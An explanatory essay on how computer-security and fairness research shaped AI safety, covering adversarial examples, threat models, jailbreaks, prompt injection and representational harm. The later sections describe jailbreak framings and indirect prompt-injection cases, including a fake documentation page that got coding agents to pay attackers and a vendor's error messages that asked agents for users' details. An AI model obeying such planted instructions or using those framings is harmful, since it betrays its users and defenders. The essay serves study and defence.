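# How computer security culture and machine-learning fairness culture shaped the meaning of AI safety

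## Where the two research communities came from

AI safety is the field of research and policy concerned with keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, though the people who work in it disagree about which harms count. Much of their work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but many of their habits come from two communities that formed earlier around other problems. Researchers in the security tradition study deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems, using methods and norms from computer security. Researchers in the fairness tradition, also called responsible AI or AI ethics, study bias, accountability and social harm in automated systems. Unlike these two groups, researchers in the alignment tradition made "safety" their main word from the start. They study how to make advanced AI pursue intended goals and avoid accidents or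 loss of control.

### From spam filters to security conferences

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories after training on examples of each. Spammers make money when it fails, so they try to make it fail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, recounts that spammers began by misspelling the words that filters looked for and padding their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images. Filter designers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that could read text in images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much as websites distort the letters in a CAPTCHA to keep out spammers' bots.

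Biggio and Roli date academic work on the problem to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a spam email past a linear classifier (one that adds up a weighted score for each feature of the message) while keeping the email readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning is suitable for settings with an opponent, and divided possible attacks into those on the training data and those on the finished system. A workshop followed in 2007 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference since renamed NeurIPS. Biggio and Roli conclude from the spam years that designers should play the attacker before release, because waiting for attacks and then patching gives no protection against an attack nobody has seen yet. To do this, designers need an explicit description of the attacker, which security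 researchers call a threat model.

The field's best-known case involves image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it in a way people can hardly perceive. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The stock illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses, is a picture of a panda. The network labels the original correctly but gives a wrong answer after someone adjusts the pixels by small, calculated amounts, even though the two versions look identical to people.

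*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains such examples mostly with arithmetic. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each value that has a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lower each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then raises the score, so with n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε × m × n. For a picture with 150,000 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 in each value, the score rises by about 10, although no single value has changed noticeably. Random noise of the same size barely affects the score, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel out.

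Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave enough like simple weighted sums for a version of the trick to work. On a standard set of handwritten digits, using larger changes that still left the digits legible, their method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training a network of the same kind on such images reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training with random noise left it between 86% and 91%. A security researcher would expect random noise to be poor preparation for changes chosen by an attacker.

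Many later papers begin the history with a 2014 conference paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and Roli call that starting date a misconception and complain that deep network researchers were rediscovering what spam and malware researchers already knew. The earlier papers support them. Still, the image work attracted most of the researchers, and Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in the two years before they wrote.

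Some adversarial-robustness researchers published at computer security conferences, where breaking a colleague's defence is a respectable contribution. *Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) cites papers from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and from USENIX Security, two of the most selective security venues, alongside others from machine-learning conferences. A typical security paper among them is *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which appeared at the IEEE symposium in 2017. In it, Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks against a recent defence that had withstood the best attacks then known, and found that the defence gave little security benefit.

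In February 2023 the subject got its own conference, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). The IEEE call for papers covered new attacks and defences, as well as work on fairness, accountability and transparency. More venues have followed, including *The Real World AI Security conference 2026*, which the Stanford Security Lab held in June 2026 as the first of a planned annual series for academics and industry.

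### From a workshop to FAccT

Fairness, accountability and transparency had been the name of a separate community since December 2014, when Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a workshop under that title at NIPS. Machine learning was starting to be used in decisions about jobs, healthcare, education and policing. Earlier that year, a White House review of "big data" had warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it, and had called for more technical expertise to prevent this. In response, the workshop description's organizers asked how a classifier could stay accurate without discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful, and whether there were practical ways to test an existing classifier against a policy. Only one of their questions, whether a classifier stays accurate once the public knows what signal it relies on, involved anything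 like an opponent. Their main concern was a system that works as its owners intend but treats some people worse than others.

The workshop became a conference, called FAT\*, in February 2018, at New York University's law school. The organisers expected more than 450 people, and the programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers. One of the two prize-winning papers worked out how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fair. The other studied a risk-prediction tool used by the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Sorelle Friedler, who co-chaired the programme committee, praised that paper for "including both statistical assessment and social context". The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, in 2019, and took the name ACM FAccT after its 2020 meeting. A related conference on AI, ethics and society, AIES,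 also started in 2018.

That 2020 meeting had separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, as well as sessions for criticism of the field itself, according to an attendee's report, *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020). The newcomers brought a sociotechnical view, which treats a system as the technology together with the people and institutions around it. On that view, an accurate model in a badly run office can still be part of a harmful system, and someone must be held accountable for it.

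In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) classified the 224 papers and abstracts from the FAccT conference between 2018 and 2021. They put 61.3% under science and engineering, 29.7% under the humanities, social sciences and arts, and 9.9% under law, with some papers in more than one class. Computer science remained the largest contributor, though legal, social-science and ethics papers became more common over the period. Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, and most of that work measured differences in outcomes between social groups.

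Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people connected with the conference. Respondents rated its success in exposing them to other disciplines at 3.95 out of 5, but gave a lower rating, 3.11, to the effect of mixing disciplines on peer review. One complained that people read a handful of papers outside their own area and then think they can contribute to it. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so these are the opinions of a small, self-selected group. Respondents named safety, along with privacy and sustainability, among the further values they wanted the conference to take up.

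### The tradition that already used the word

By then another community had been using "safety" for years. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace that community to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, argued that a machine far more capable than humans could turn out extremely well or catastrophically badly, and that research on aligning it therefore has to come first. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, finds an earlier version of the worry in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines could come to dominate people as they grew more capable.

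In June 2016 machine-learning researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to turn these concerns into ordinary experimental work. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined their subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They noted that public discussion often called this "AI safety". They distanced themselves somewhat from Bostrom's scenarios, which they thought could lead to needlessly speculative argument. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post introducing the paper, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

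Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which can go wrong in five ways:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (a negative side effect).
- It covers a mess with something it cannot see through, having learned that it earns reward when it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to work out which stray objects people want to keep, when it cannot ask about every one (scalable oversight).
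- It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It uses in an office the methods it learned on a factory floor (distributional shift).

In the cleaning-robot examples of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016), nobody attacks the robot or asks whether it cleans some people's offices better than others'. Near the end, the paper lists fairness and security among several neighbouring subjects, which it calls urgent and promising. It gives a one-line question for each and cites Barreno's work under security. A footnote separates security, where a criminal attacks a legitimate system, from abuse, where a criminal uses an AI system to attack somebody else. Under distributional shift, the paper also mentions in passing that a language model might output offensive text with high confidence that nothing is wrong with it.

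### How a chatbot learns to refuse

AI safety became a central concern after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A chatbot starts as a language model, which its developer trains on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. At this stage, the model can continue almost any text, whether a chemistry lesson or instructions for making a poison, and does not consistently help or refuse.

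Developers create that tendency with further training. They first show the model example conversations with good replies, which for some requests are refusals. Then they have people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answer a person would prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot, over many rounds of trial and error, towards answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use the second model because no company could pay people to judge every answer, which is the same problem of scalable oversight that the cleaning robot raised. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked on *Concrete Problems*, published an influential early version of the method with colleagues in 2017. Developers have since handed part of the judging to other AI models, which work from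 written rules.

This training teaches the model to tend to refuse certain kinds of request. The model learns from examples rather than checking each request against a list of banned topics, so it can misjudge a request that resembles none of those examples. Many developers therefore add separate filters that screen what users type and what the model writes, and the training and filters together make up the guardrails.

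A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its guardrails are meant to block. Someone might ask for forbidden instructions as dialogue in a novel, or spread the request over several harmless-looking questions. Guardrails can also block legitimate requests, such as a nurse asking what dose is fatal in order to avoid giving it. Roytburg and Miller describe the underlying conflict as one between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which the system must either attempt or refuse a task that carries some risk of harm.

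This behaviour was relevant to all three traditions. To security researchers, a jailbreak looked much like an adversarial example written in words. Fairness researchers could ask whose questions the model refused and whom its answers demeaned. Alignment researchers could test whether training can make a model behave as its designers intend. The 2016 footnote's clear distinction between attacking a legitimate system and abusing one also no longer held, because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a crime does both.

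### Epistemic cultures, and people who belong to several

Researchers who study the same thing can still disagree about what counts as knowledge of it. Sociologists of science call a community's shared way of deciding this its epistemic culture. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) applied the idea to the AI safety community, by which they meant roughly the alignment tradition and the movements around it. They studied how the community produces knowledge and recruits members through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Their opening sketch follows a student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, argues on the forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company while still reading safety papers from the same forums. The student develops moral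 conviction and technical judgement together, and each strengthens the other.

Much of this happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. A forecast on a web forum can carry more weight there than it would with reviewers at a security conference, who want to see a working attack. FAccT reviewers may accept a set of interviews or a legal argument as a research result. Ahmed and colleagues did not examine those other communities in depth, so this comparison goes beyond their evidence.

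Not every researcher fits into one tradition, either. When Roytburg and Miller scored conference authors by the vocabulary of their papers, 51% of those with two or more papers mixed the language of safety with that of ethics. Keywords are a crude way to assign people to traditions, but some individual careers also span more than one. Ilya Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow both co-wrote the 2013 paper on imperceptible changes to images, and Amodei and colleagues thank both for comments on *Concrete Problems*. IEEE listed Moritz Hardt, who co-organised the fairness workshop in 2014, as a keynote speaker for SaTML in 2026. However, the software engineer Houssam Kherraz, writing in *Technology Ethics* in 2022, was surprised at how little security and fairness specialists seemed to talk to each other. He thought they had strikingly similar complaints about their employers and colleagues.

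## Threat models: the attacker in security research

Preparing for an attacker is different from preparing for an accident. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number she calculates from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. An eavesdropper, Eve, can easily get round this by changing the message and sending it to Bob with a new checksum that matches. To catch her, Alice needs an authentication code, which depends on a key that only she and Bob have.

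Whether the checksum is good enough depends on the threats Alice faces. A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do.

### Goal, knowledge and abilities

Security researchers usually describe an attacker's goal by the property it threatens, typically confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what its owner intends) or availability (the system works when people need it). *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adds a distinction for attacks on classifiers. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer, as when someone tries to pass for a specific employee at a face-recognition gate, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier makes any mistake.

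A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and training data, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the answers, perhaps for a limited number of tries.

Abilities are mostly a matter of which inputs the attacker can submit. Gilmer and colleagues set out five possibilities and looked for a realistic case of each:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
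|---|---|
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| Any input with a certain content | Spam that still has to advertise something, or malware that still has to run |
| Any input that would not make a person suspicious | A disguise that has to get past security guards as well as a camera |
| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
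| A given input, with a change nobody can notice | None found |

Threat models also specify whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a model on them. If the defender moves first, the defender's model has to withstand attacks that nobody has designed yet.

### Judging a system by its worst case

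Machine-learning researchers normally test a system on a sample of ordinary inputs and report how it does on average:

average loss = E[L(f(x), y)], for pairs (x, y) drawn from D

Here f is the system, x is an input, f(x) is the system's output and y is the correct output. The loss L measures how bad the output is; in the simplest case it is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a mistake. D is the distribution of ordinary inputs, or how often each kind occurs, and E is the average over D.

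Security researchers replace the average with a maximum:

worst-case loss = max L(f(x′), y′), over all x′ in A

A is the set of inputs that the attacker can submit, x′ is any one of them, and y′ is the correct output for it. The attacker chooses x′, so it doesn't matter how common x′ is. Suppose a filter fails on one input in a million. Its average loss is 0.000001, but if the attacker can find and submit that input, its worst-case loss is 1. Gilmer and colleagues describe a result on an artificial dataset in which a model erred on fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million, but an attacker could still reliably find mistakes.

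A defender who accepts this standard tries to build the f with the smallest worst-case loss, which is a minimax problem. The threat model defines A. If A is too small, the system looks secure, but only against an unrealistically weak attacker. If A contains every possible input, perhaps no useful system can meet the standard.

Research on small changes to images combines the two formulas. The researcher draws an ordinary image x, looks for the most damaging change δ of size at most ε, and reports the share of images whose altered version x + δ fools the model. Each change is a worst case, but the result is an average over starting images, so, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, it guarantees nothing about any particular image.

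Finding the worst inputs is also hard. In practice researchers search for them, and a weak search misses them and makes the system look better than it is. This is one reason so many published defences failed soon after publication, including seven of the nine that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

### Why defenders assume that the attacker knows the design

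Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how the system works. They call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. For example, an attacker who knows exactly how a message authentication code works should still be unable to forge one without the key. Designs are hard to keep secret because employees leave, equipment gets stolen, and outsiders can learn a lot by watching how a system responds. If a key leaks, users can pick another one, but replacing a whole design is slow and expensive.

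A classifier fits the principle less neatly because it has no equivalent of a key. In white-box tests, researchers give the attacker full knowledge of the system, including its weights. Some developers publish their weights, and secrecy may not help the others much, since Szegedy and colleagues found that an image altered to fool one network could fool another. Assuming a fully informed attacker also exposes defences that work only while nobody knows about them. Several research groups proposed detecting altered images by their unusual statistics. Such a detector can catch an attacker who chose a method before the detector existed, but Carlini and Wagner broke many of these detectors by designing attacks to evade them.

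Gilmer and colleagues think the assumption that an attacker has full knowledge is too generous in some settings. For example, a social media company might ban a user the first time he tries to upload a forbidden image, which leaves him little chance to study the detector.

### When the user becomes the attacker

A spammer is an outsider who wants to get something past a filter to somebody else. With a chatbot, the possible attacker is the customer, and what the developer has to protect is the model's tendency to refuse. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, defend this way of looking at jailbreaks. Their argument goes roughly like this:

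1. Security research protects particular properties of a system, and it can study an attack on such a property without first working out what damage would follow.
2. The guardrail is a critical property of a chatbot. Its integrity consists in the model's continuing to refuse what the developer wants it to refuse, even when a user tries to manipulate it.
3. A jailbreak breaks that property, so it is a security failure even if the answer the user gets is harmless.
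4. Models are becoming more powerful, and the harm that someone could do with a jailbroken one will grow.
5. By studying the guardrail now, researchers prepare to control those later models.

Qi and colleagues were answering critics who often cite the example of asking a chatbot how to build a bomb. The critics say that jailbroken models give naive and impractical answers, so the attacks pose no real danger. On this view, researchers judge attacks by their own rules, and whether an attack succeeds affects no one else.

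Qi and colleagues concede that the hazards from the models of the time were moderate. They also accept that this is a self-contained game, but defend it as ordinary security thinking. Cryptographers similarly call a cipher broken before anyone has used the weakness to read a valuable message.

That reply is convincing about what to call a jailbreak, but less convincing about why anyone should spend years on harmless ones. That work is justified only if the lessons from today's guardrails carry over to later, more dangerous models, and research on images gives some reason to doubt that they will. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the small-change problem as a toy problem that was easy to measure, and hoped that its solution would generalise. The best solutions instead optimised the measure directly, and they did not seem to help against other kinds of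 attack. However, models have become much more capable since 2024, as Qi and colleagues expected, so the bomb example is now a weaker objection.

The same paper also contrasts average-case and worst-case reasoning about risk. Refusal training follows the average-loss formula, with the forbidden requests that developers collect standing in for D. Averaging works well for accidents, because their frequencies stay fairly stable and past data are a decent guide. But attackers change their methods, and someone who knows how to trigger a failure that happens by chance once in a million times can make it happen every time. Security researchers therefore reason from the worst case, and a single successful attack can be enough to discredit a defence.

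Qi and colleagues recommend testing refusal training separately against accidents, where it reduces harm, and against deliberate attacks, where it was easy to bypass. In practice the two overlap, because many people who provoke a chatbot are curious or bored rather than malicious. Qi and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed publicly in 2016.

Calling the user an attacker can also affect who is to blame. If a company releases a model without guardrails and somebody gets hurt, Qi and colleagues think a US court could hold the company liable. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the guardrails, the court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. They stress that this area of law is unsettled.

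### Criticism from inside the field

Security-minded researchers had themselves complained about self-contained games before ChatGPT was released. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defending image classifiers against small changes to the images. Nearly all of the papers assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly. Many described the danger as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers would face those restrictions.

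The usual example of an attack was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing one anyway.

They made the same point with an experiment on handwritten digits, using the best defence then available, which had withstood many attempts to break it with small changes. They ignored the limit on the size of changes and altered only the background. The digits remained perfectly readable, but the model got every image wrong. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also worked well, typically took about six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

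Many of the defences made models err more often on ordinary, unaltered inputs, which can help an attacker who submits such inputs until the model makes a mistake.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this in the paper. He argued that the number of mistakes matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a hardened model made more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so it was the better choice only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. This approach brings probability back into security reasoning, because the developer estimates how likely an attack is while still assuming the worst about the attack itself. Goodfellow also defended work on small changes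 as basic research that might become useful for security later.

Five years later, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined what attackers actually do. Many attacks on images rely on the gradient, which is calculated from the model's weights and shows how each small change to the input would affect the output. The group, from universities and industry, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real case that involved gradients or adversarial examples. The idea for the paper came from a 2022 research seminar, where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

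A security company then gave the researchers data from a working detector of phishing websites, the fake pages that criminals use to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks.

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that threat models should include the attacker's costs. A real attacker picks the cheapest method that works, and researchers usually measure cost by counting the inputs an attack needs. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 inputs and the third-placed team needed 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the count was a poor measure of each team's work. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the top security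 conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

They also value defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since most real attackers are like that. This goes against Kerckhoffs's principle, or at least against treating it as the only standard. An inexpensive filter that stops most phishers is worth having even if an expert could get past it.

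At the end of their conference talk, they returned to whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." An incident database is weak evidence here because it omits successful attacks that nobody notices. The argument has continued since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case about network intrusion detection software, where an attacker can't see the model's gradients and outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a counterargument. An attacker without gradients could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat, so the gradient attack may still be a fair stand-in for a slower method that real people can use.

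### Prompt injection: real attackers and ordinary methods

AI agents have made part of this argument out of date. An agent is a language model that can use tools to browse the web, read email, run programs or spend money for its user. The jailbreak threat model treats the user as a possible attacker, but in an indirect prompt injection the user is the victim. Someone else plants instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies this attacker as an outsider with black-box knowledge whose goal is to compromise integrity. The attacker does not need access to the conversation between user and agent, only a way to put text on a web page, in an email or in a document that the agent will open.

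Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, that language models have no such separation. It recommended thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that an outsider can talk into misusing its powers.

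Khodayari et al. (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common the practice is. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases, added results from two other search services, and checked the matches, confirming 15,387 injections. In the main web sample, site operators had planted about 80% of the injections on their own sites. Some wanted AI models to speak well of them, but more were trying to protect their content or detect bots. The most common template is just an instruction to return random numbers. Google researchers who searched the same public web archive attributed most of what they found to site authors' experiments or pranks, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

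Some of the attackers are criminals. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. In one, the attackers used a fake software documentation page to instruct coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying into their cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested the page on its own agent with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. The attackers wrote plain instructions and pushed their sites up the search rankings, neither of which requires gradients, as Apruzzese and colleagues would have predicted.

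A case from September 2026 complicates Qi and colleagues' picture of the guardrail as something to protect. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that a hacking group put a request for help with a nuclear weapon inside malware aimed at a target in Ukraine. According to the security company ESET, the group hoped that an AI model examining the malware would stop at the request and never analyse the rest. Here the guardrail works as trained, and the attacker uses it to make the model unavailable to the defender. Training a model to refuse more readily could make this trick easier.

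The attacker can also be a company that the user chose to deal with. In December 2026, a developer noticed that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages with instructions for his AI agent to provide his login name, his internet address and the agent's own operating instructions (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. The developer's checks indicated that the messages came from Alibaba's servers, so Alice's authentication code would not have helped him. It can prove who sent a message but not whether an agent should obey it.

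How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the threat model. Khodayari and colleagues tested real injections on 13 models summarising web pages. The models complied in at most 8% of trials when given a page as plain text, and in about 1% or less when given it with its structure intact. The survey of threats to agents cites tests with success rates above 60%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with prize money, where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. An attack usually counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave its user no sign of it. Success rates ran from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Dziemian and colleagues regard these results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because the contestants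 could see the conversation so far and knew which action to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. Even 0.5% is not very reassuring by the worst-case standard. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The NCSC doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely. The Record quotes its warning that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" that organisations have to manage through careful design and operation. That may mean giving agents fewer powers, so that an attacker who gets through can't do much.

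## Harm: the affected group in fairness research

Fairness researchers mostly study harm that has no attacker behind it. They start with the people a system affects and ask whether it treats some of them worse than others. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) recounts how Amazon developed a program to rank job applicants, which marked down CVs that contained the word "women", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected for such terms, but the program still disfavoured women. Nobody had tampered with it. It had learned well from the company's past hiring, which had also disfavoured women. Amazon gave up on the project.

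### Denied something, or demeaned

Fairness researchers say a system does allocative harm when it unfairly withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as credit or a job, from members of a social group. It does representational harm when it demeans a group, portrays the group less favourably than others or fails to recognise that the group exists. Kate Crawford of Microsoft explained the two kinds in a keynote at NIPS in 2017. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits the distinction to a 2017 paper that Solon Barocas, a co-organiser of the 2014 fairness workshop, wrote with colleagues.

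Language models supply many examples of representational harm. In researchers' tests, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. A model might also define a family as a married man and woman with children, which leaves out many families. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers train language models to reproduce the patterns in human writing. A model that repeats a stereotype from its training data may therefore be doing well at the task its developers set.

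Some of these harms show up only across many outputs. A model might write a hundred fantasy stories, each harmless on its own, and never make the villain a woman. A tester has to compare the stories to notice this, whereas one transcript is enough to prove that a jailbreak worked.

A stereotype can also keep somebody from getting a job, and researchers have often relied on that link without checking it. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software. Thirty gave allocative harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Other papers measured stereotypes and warned of possible harm if an employer used the software to screen CVs.

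Blodgett and colleagues think that representational harm needs no such justification. They argue that language helps maintain social hierarchies because people who look down on a dialect often look down on its speakers. Their argument draws on sociolinguistics and does not establish how much a particular output harms the person who reads it. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) propose extending the definition to include effects on what people think and feel, and they outline what measuring those effects would require.

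### Why a model is not fair by itself

Computer scientists often describe a program by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. This abstraction lets them reuse the same code in many places. Early fairness researchers treated fairness the same way, as a property of a program that a designer could define and then improve. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this a category error. They were criticising their own field. One of them, Sorelle Friedler, had co-chaired the FAT\* programme committee the year before.

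Selbst and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a model alone whether a result will be fair. In their view, people who call something fair are usually judging a result, such as going to jail or losing a job. A court or an employer produces that result, and the model is only one part of the process.

Their main example is the risk score that some courts consult before a trial. A program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, and a judge then releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention. The developer might promise that racial groups will be treated nearly equally if the court uses certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. But judges follow the scores inconsistently.

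Suppose the program scores 1,000 defendants from each of two groups and rates 200 in each group as high-risk. If judges detain only those people, they detain 20% of each group. But suppose they also detain 80 of the remaining 800 people in the first group and 40 of the remaining 800 in the second. They then detain 28% of the first group and 24% of the second, and nobody could discover this difference by examining the program.

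The case shows that the developer's promise about the score doesn't cover who goes to jail. Testing the score alone can still be useful, because if the program wrongly rated far more people in one group as high-risk, the court would want to know before any judge saw the ratings. If the law required judges to follow the score, the developer's promise about detention would hold.

Selbst and colleagues also argue that, even with the whole procedure in view, what counts as fair depends on the setting. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for another reason may not, although the outcome is the same. Which errors matter also depends on the setting. If a CV screen wrongly lets someone through, the employer wastes an interview, but a risk score that is wrongly high can keep a person locked up. Someone has to choose which error to care about, because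 no formula can settle it.

Leaving out the judge is what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap, one of five traps they describe. The same courtroom can illustrate the other four. A county might adopt a tool built for another county, where people miss hearings for different reasons (the portability trap). The developer might reduce fairness to a formula when people still disagree about what fairness means (the formalism trap). Judges might defer to the score or resist it, and so change the system that the developer studied (the ripple effect trap). A court might never ask whether it needs a program at all (the solutionism trap). If defendants miss hearings mainly because they are poor, help with getting to court might do more good than a better score.

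### From risk scores to language models

A risk score has a clear purpose and an identifiable group of people subject to it. A language model has neither, because its developer may not know who will use it or for what. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT conference paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues traced how such a model could still harm particular groups.

Bender and colleagues began with the training data. OpenAI had collected the text for GPT-2, an earlier model, by following links posted on Reddit, a discussion site. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering such data can skew it further. One large collection of web text left out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues pointed out that this would also remove pages that gay and transgender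 people had written for one another.

A model trained on such data reproduces the views of the people who write most, including their prejudices. Readers who belong to the groups insulted in its output may suffer psychological harm, and other readers may come to believe the stereotypes and act on them. Bender and colleagues explicitly separated these risks, which arise "without malicious intent", from what bad actors might do, such as filling extremist message boards with generated text.

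Fairness researchers also drew attention to indirect stakeholders, people whom a system affects although they never use it. In one example, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. He was neither the user whom a security researcher might suspect nor an attacker's victim. Bender and colleagues extended this concern to energy use, asking whether people in the Maldives should bear the climate costs of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones in Dhivehi, their language.

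The paper's title comes from its description of a language model as a system that stitches together patterns of words without reference to meaning. That description is hard to apply to 2026 models, but most of the harms in the paper don't depend on it. A more capable model can learn the same stereotypes, and readers may find its text more convincing.

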